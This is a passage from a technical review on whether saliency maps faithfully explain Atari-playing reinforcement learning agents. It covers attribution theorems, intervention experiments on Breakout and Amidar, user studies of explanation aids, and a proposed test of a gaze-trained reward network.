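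| rises to 1.2 at x = 0.4, then falls with slope −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(0.5) − f(0) = 1 for all three networks, so the score can't show which way the output will move. The general proof likewise takes any behaviour near the current input and any score, and constructs a model that has both by bending the function between the current input and the baseline.

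The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about, and that the class of possible models includes the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption. The result is a worst case over all such models, so it doesn't mean every map from these methods is wrong. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that for a simple family of polynomials, the score had the wrong sign 25 to 50 percent of the time.

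The theorem doesn't apply to blur maps, because their squared changes don't add up to a fixed difference in output. Masking whole objects isn't complete either. In the Pong example with two equal signals, each object scores 0, although removing both changes the logit by 1. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient maps, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these give the correct answer for small enough changes. Relevance propagation resembles the methods in the family because its scores have a fixed total, but it uses no baseline, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

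A method that the theorem does not cover can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues write that there are still no mathematical results on when perturbation methods are reliable. In their experiments on three sets of images, gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all did about as badly as guessing. Those experiments changed single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range, which is quite different from removing a ball, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods find objects in Atari frames.

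Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the network as many times as it takes to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing one pixel by at most δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the pixel. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such a pixel is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a chance of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. For ten pixels, the estimate is roughly 20,000 runs, about as many as 78 blur maps require. Testing whole objects can take far fewer runs when researchers can redraw the frame, because they can move the ball and see whether the chosen action changes.

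### An Atari console with a known mechanism

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained network. Maier and colleagues therefore studied the Atari console itself, whose workings are completely known. They built two software versions of the console that allow gradients to pass from the screen back to the game's program, its memory and the joystick. For all 64 games they tested, both versions matched an established emulator in every pixel and every byte of memory.

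The idea comes from neuroscience. As Maier and colleagues recount, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to a MOS 6502 processor, the chip that the Atari's processor is based on. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised.

A console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradients. Maier and colleagues therefore ran the console unchanged but replaced its discrete steps with smooth approximations when calculating gradients, so the gradients are estimates.

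In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon to the right. But the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero everywhere, because the cannon moves in whole pixels and an infinitesimal change in the joystick signal doesn't move it. A saliency map based on this gradient would be black, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

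Maier and colleagues recovered the connection by treating the cannon's position as continuous and blending neighbouring pixels. All of the new gradient for "right" fell on the cannon's moving edges. Calculating in the other direction, from a rightward movement of the cannon back to the joystick, correctly gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

This clearly shows that a gradient can be zero where there is a strong effect. It is weaker evidence that the repaired gradient would help with an unknown system, because Maier and colleagues knew where the connection was broken and designed the repair for that point. With a trained network, researchers may not know whether a region is dark because it has no influence or because the gradient can't pass through a step in the computation.

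The console also doesn't yet test saliency maps of game-playing agents. Maier and colleagues state that they did not study a learned agent or rank methods. The gradients explain how the machine turns a joystick movement into a picture, whereas an agent's network turns a picture into a joystick movement. For learned agents, a planted cue such as the hint pixels is still the closest thing to a known answer, although researchers have to measure separately how much each network relies on it.

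## Whether people draw the right conclusions from a saliency map

Even a faithful saliency map does not explain an agent's play. Someone has to interpret the bright region and connect it to what the agent did. Suppose a researcher sees a bright ball on a Breakout agent's map and concludes that the agent returns the ball because it tracks it. The argument has three parts:

1. The region around the ball is salient.
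2. Therefore the agent has learned to represent the ball.
3. Therefore this representation produces the agent's returns.

When a saliency map highlights the ball, it shows only that changing those pixels in that frame changes the agent's output. It doesn't show that the agent represents the ball, which would require the network to respond to the ball in the same way when it is elsewhere. A network that had memorised a few hundred frames could produce the same map without doing this. Nor does the map show that the representation produces the agent's returns, which is a claim about cause and effect over many decisions. A network can register where the ball is without using this to steer the paddle.

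### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on four types of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took the salient region to be the agent's focus.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
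| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

One 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues accounts for 17 of the 46 claims, so it heavily affects the totals. The result is slightly better when counting papers instead of claims, but still only two of the 11 papers tested any of their explanations.

Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it knew from training. The agent went past the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred from generated images that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They then watched it play and found that it mostly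 died of suffocation.

Atrey and colleagues object that some claims based on saliency maps can't be tested. Their example is a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This claim is vague, but it could be made testable. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy should not change how often it fires. It is harder to think of a test for Yang and colleagues' claim that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its target.

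### A format for testable claims

To make such claims easier to test, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed format:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

Testing a claim in this format requires changing the concept's circumstances without destroying the concept. The paper distinguishes three kinds of change to an image.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
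|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays the same | stays the same | adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stays the same | mirroring a symmetrical screen |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | moving the player somewhere else |

Blurring is usually a distortion. Whether a change to the game state preserves the concept depends on which concept the claim is about. For example, moving the player doesn't change the score display, but it does change the player's distance from the enemies.

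The researchers made their changes in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let the experimenter set the game state directly. They trained agents with A2C, using DQN's convolutional layers, and made gradient, blur and object maps for each altered state. The trained network stayed the same, so if it had learned a general concept, they expected the saliency to follow that concept to its new position.

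### The tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player who opens a tunnel through the wall can send the ball above the wall, where it breaks many bricks in a row. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map of a frame that contained one. The usual explanation, written in the recommended format, is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and this makes it aim the ball there.

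Atrey and colleagues tested whether the bright patch follows the tunnel when the wall moves. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the wall to the left and more salient when they shifted it to the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the wall, and when they mirrored the ball, paddle and wall together. They conclude that the saliency depends on the tunnel's location and not just on its presence.

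This is good evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels anywhere in the wall. The agent could still be aiming at a tunnel in one familiar place, since an agent that always digs on the same side gets no practice with tunnels elsewhere.

The test also measured saliency, not whether the agent aims the ball at tunnels. To test aiming, researchers could put tunnels in different columns, let the agent play on, and count how often the ball enters each one. Repeating this with an agent that moves the paddle without aiming would show how often the ball enters a tunnel by chance.

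### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One possible explanation is that the agent uses the score as a guide to where it is on a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 time steps:

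- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it at every step

All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score display stayed close to what it had been without the change. The correlations between the change in points and the change in object saliency were 0.274, 0.142, 0.041 and 0.119, in the order of the list, and the highest accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. For blur maps, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.02.

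Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the object correlations are insignificant, but in their table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). This discrepancy matters little, because successive time steps are not independent and the p-values are therefore too low. The correlations are also hard to interpret because the researchers froze an agent's reward and set its saliency to zero when it died, so early deaths alone could have produced some correlation.

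They correctly conclude that the same saliency can accompany quite different behaviour. But the experiment also partly supports the map, which marked the score as important, because changing the score did harm the agent's play. The map could not show how the agent used the score.

The experiment doesn't fully answer that question either. An agent might play badly because it has lost its place on a memorised route or because it has never seen 3,000 on the screen so early in a game. A more specific test would show the agent the score from a different point on its usual route. If it uses the score to look up its next move, it should make the moves it usually makes at that other point.

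### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of play and measured each enemy's distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured saliency again. The table shows the correlations between distance and saliency. A negative value means the enemy was more salient when it was closer.

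| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for about −0.030. The paper gives a p-value of 0.35, but a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would be highly significant.

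In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, and all five correlations are significant, so Atrey and colleagues go too far in reporting no correlation for any of the methods. But these correlations mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so something else that varies during normal play, such as the player's place on the board, may have caused them. This makes the case for intervention stronger than if there had been no correlation, because the blur maps alone would have supported the wrong explanation.

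Even so, the experiment tests whether saliency follows distance, not whether the agent avoids enemies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) tested another Amidar agent, which they had trained with DQN. It appeared to dodge skilfully, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning into a side passage at the last moment. But its score fell sharply whenever they removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player.

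Removing enemies makes the game easier, so greater difficulty can't explain the drop in performance. Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and they compared it to an actor following a script. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how people watching such an agent may see tactics that it doesn't have. The paper proposes showing them how the agent plays in altered but valid versions of the game.

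### Maps as a starting point for experiments

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their evidence comes from two games and from A2C agents with one network design, none of which learned from human play. They also chose the three hypotheses after watching for unusual, interesting or popular behaviours, so the results do not show how many of the 46 published claims are false.

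The best argument for saliency maps is that they are useful for exploration. Without the map, few people would have thought to tamper with the score in Amidar. Maps can also expose a glaring fault, as they did with the planted hint pixels. Some of the problems come from how researchers have used the maps. Beylier and colleagues note that most studies map a single agent on a few frames and then judge the pictures by eye. They instead measured many agents and then recoloured the bricks to test what the maps suggested.

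This reply justifies using maps to choose experiments, but not accepting explanations that nobody has tested. It also works better for bright regions than for dark ones, since a researcher who tests only the highlighted regions will miss any cue that stays dark because another cue carries the same information.

### What people learn from the maps

Even the experts who publish saliency maps may misread them. Several studies have tested whether the maps help other people understand an agent or predict its behavior.

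Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Pac-Man's next move. One group saw screenshots, and the other saw object saliency maps. The maps influenced the answers. In one trial, 75 percent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60 percent of the map group expected it to continue down towards some pellets. But Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the study in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* and found no clear advantage for the maps.

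In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game they had built. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing the agent's predicted rewards, both, or neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The effect of the maps themselves was weaker and not significant (p = 0.086).

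The participants also predicted the agent's next move in 14 situations. Their accuracy varied widely between situations and did not improve with practice in any group. In three situations, the people with both explanations did worst, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them, and those with neither did best. The tutorial had introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to think a map shows where the agent is looking.

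The most informative Atari experiment is by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, because it compared people who saw maps with people who did not. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short videos of them. The videos contained either random moments or moments when the choice of action mattered a lot, and half the participants saw relevance maps laid over the videos.

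People who saw random moments correctly chose the better of two agents 54 percent of the time without maps and 65 percent with them (p = 0.062). With the selected moments, they were right 70 percent of the time without maps and 71 percent with them. Maps did not help people identify the objects that mattered most to an agent. They slightly improved written descriptions of its strategy when the videos showed the selected moments (p = 0.088). These two near-significant results are weak evidence, because the researchers ran nine tests of the maps. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23 percent chance of getting at least two p-values below 0.1.

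Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, agents that had not yet learned what was important had maps that were bright in many places, and some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to consider more information. People with AI expertise did better with the maps than without them at choosing the stronger agent, but there were only 17 of them.

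In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Guessing would therefore be right 25 percent of the time. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The two right-hand columns cover the answers that participants rated "confident" or "very confident".

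| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

People shown saliency maps did no better than guessing at identifying the agent's goal, and their confident answers were barely more accurate. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. The task tests SARFA on something it was not designed to do, since it shows what affects the next action rather than a long-term goal. But researchers often use saliency maps to infer goals, as in the claim about the Breakout tunnel.

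These studies don't show that maps reliably improve people's predictions or that maps make people more confident. Huber, Weitz and colleagues found no notable difference in confidence between people with and without maps. Towers and colleagues found that people using a map can be confident and wrong, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the map caused the confidence. The 2018 survey of 31 students had a more favourable result, but the students' task was to notice a planted cue, which is much easier to see on a map than a strategy is.

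In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants answered yes or no to whether a saliency map was reasonable and matched their own understanding. Maps that confirm what people already believe score well on such a test. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) instead recommend tasks with a correct answer, such as predicting the next action or saying which change to the game would make the agent act differently. The second task comes closest to testing what a causal explanation should provide.

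### A proposed test: moving the ball

The claim that a gaze-trained Breakout network "attends to the ball" rests on a map in which the ball is bright. Saran and colleagues did not move the ball to check it. The network in question is a T-REX reward network, and a separate PPO agent plays the game, so a testable version has to cover both:

If a saliency map highlights the ball, a viewer might conclude that the reward network has learned where the ball is relative to the paddle. On this interpretation, the network gives higher rewards when the paddle is about to return the ball, and the agent learns to return it as a result.

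The test would need several reward networks trained with the gaze loss and several trained without it. It could run as follows.

1. Rebuild frames from held-out human games in ToyBox, and check that each network gives them about the same reward as the originals.
2. Move the ball sideways through empty space and make new blur maps. The network receives four frames, so the ball has to move by the same distance in all of them. Otherwise its speed and direction would change too.
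3. Choose moments when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Move the ball so that the paddle will miss it, and compare the rewards. As a control, move the ball and paddle together.
4. Train new PPO agents on the gaze-trained networks' rewards, but redraw the ball in the reward network's input at a position from another moment. The PPO agents themselves still receive the true frames.

| Measurement | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
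|---|---|---|
| Blur map after moving the ball | the bright patch follows the ball | the patch stays where it was or disappears |
| Reward when the paddle will miss | falls | stays the same |
| Reward when ball and paddle move together | stays about the same | changes as much as for a miss |
| Score of agents trained with the redrawn ball | falls well below that of ordinary gaze-trained agents | stays about the same |

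Small changes in reward can matter because T-REX adds up rewards over a snippet of play. If two snippets of 50 frames are otherwise equal, a difference of 0.1 per frame raises the network's predicted probability that one is better from 50 to 99.3 percent. Researchers should therefore judge the size of a change by its effect on such comparisons.

If the bright patch follows the ball but the network's reward doesn't fall when the paddle is about to miss, the network responds to the ball without representing whether the paddle will reach it. It might give high rewards when the ball is above the wall, and an agent trained on those rewards could learn to dig tunnels. Moving the ball up and down would test this.

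The networks trained without gaze are an essential comparison. If moving the ball changes their rewards as much as it changes those of the networks trained with gaze, the dark ball on the published map was misleading, and the gaze loss doesn't explain the difference in scores.

Training new agents takes the most compute of any step, but only this step tests whether the reward network's response to the ball improves play. Moving the ball during a game would test only the PPO agent. Redrawing the ball also makes the reward noisier, which could slow learning with any reward network that responds to the ball. Removing the ball from the reward network's input would avoid this noise. If agents trained with the gaze-trained networks lose their advantage both when the ball is redrawn and when it is removed, noise is unlikely to be the reason.
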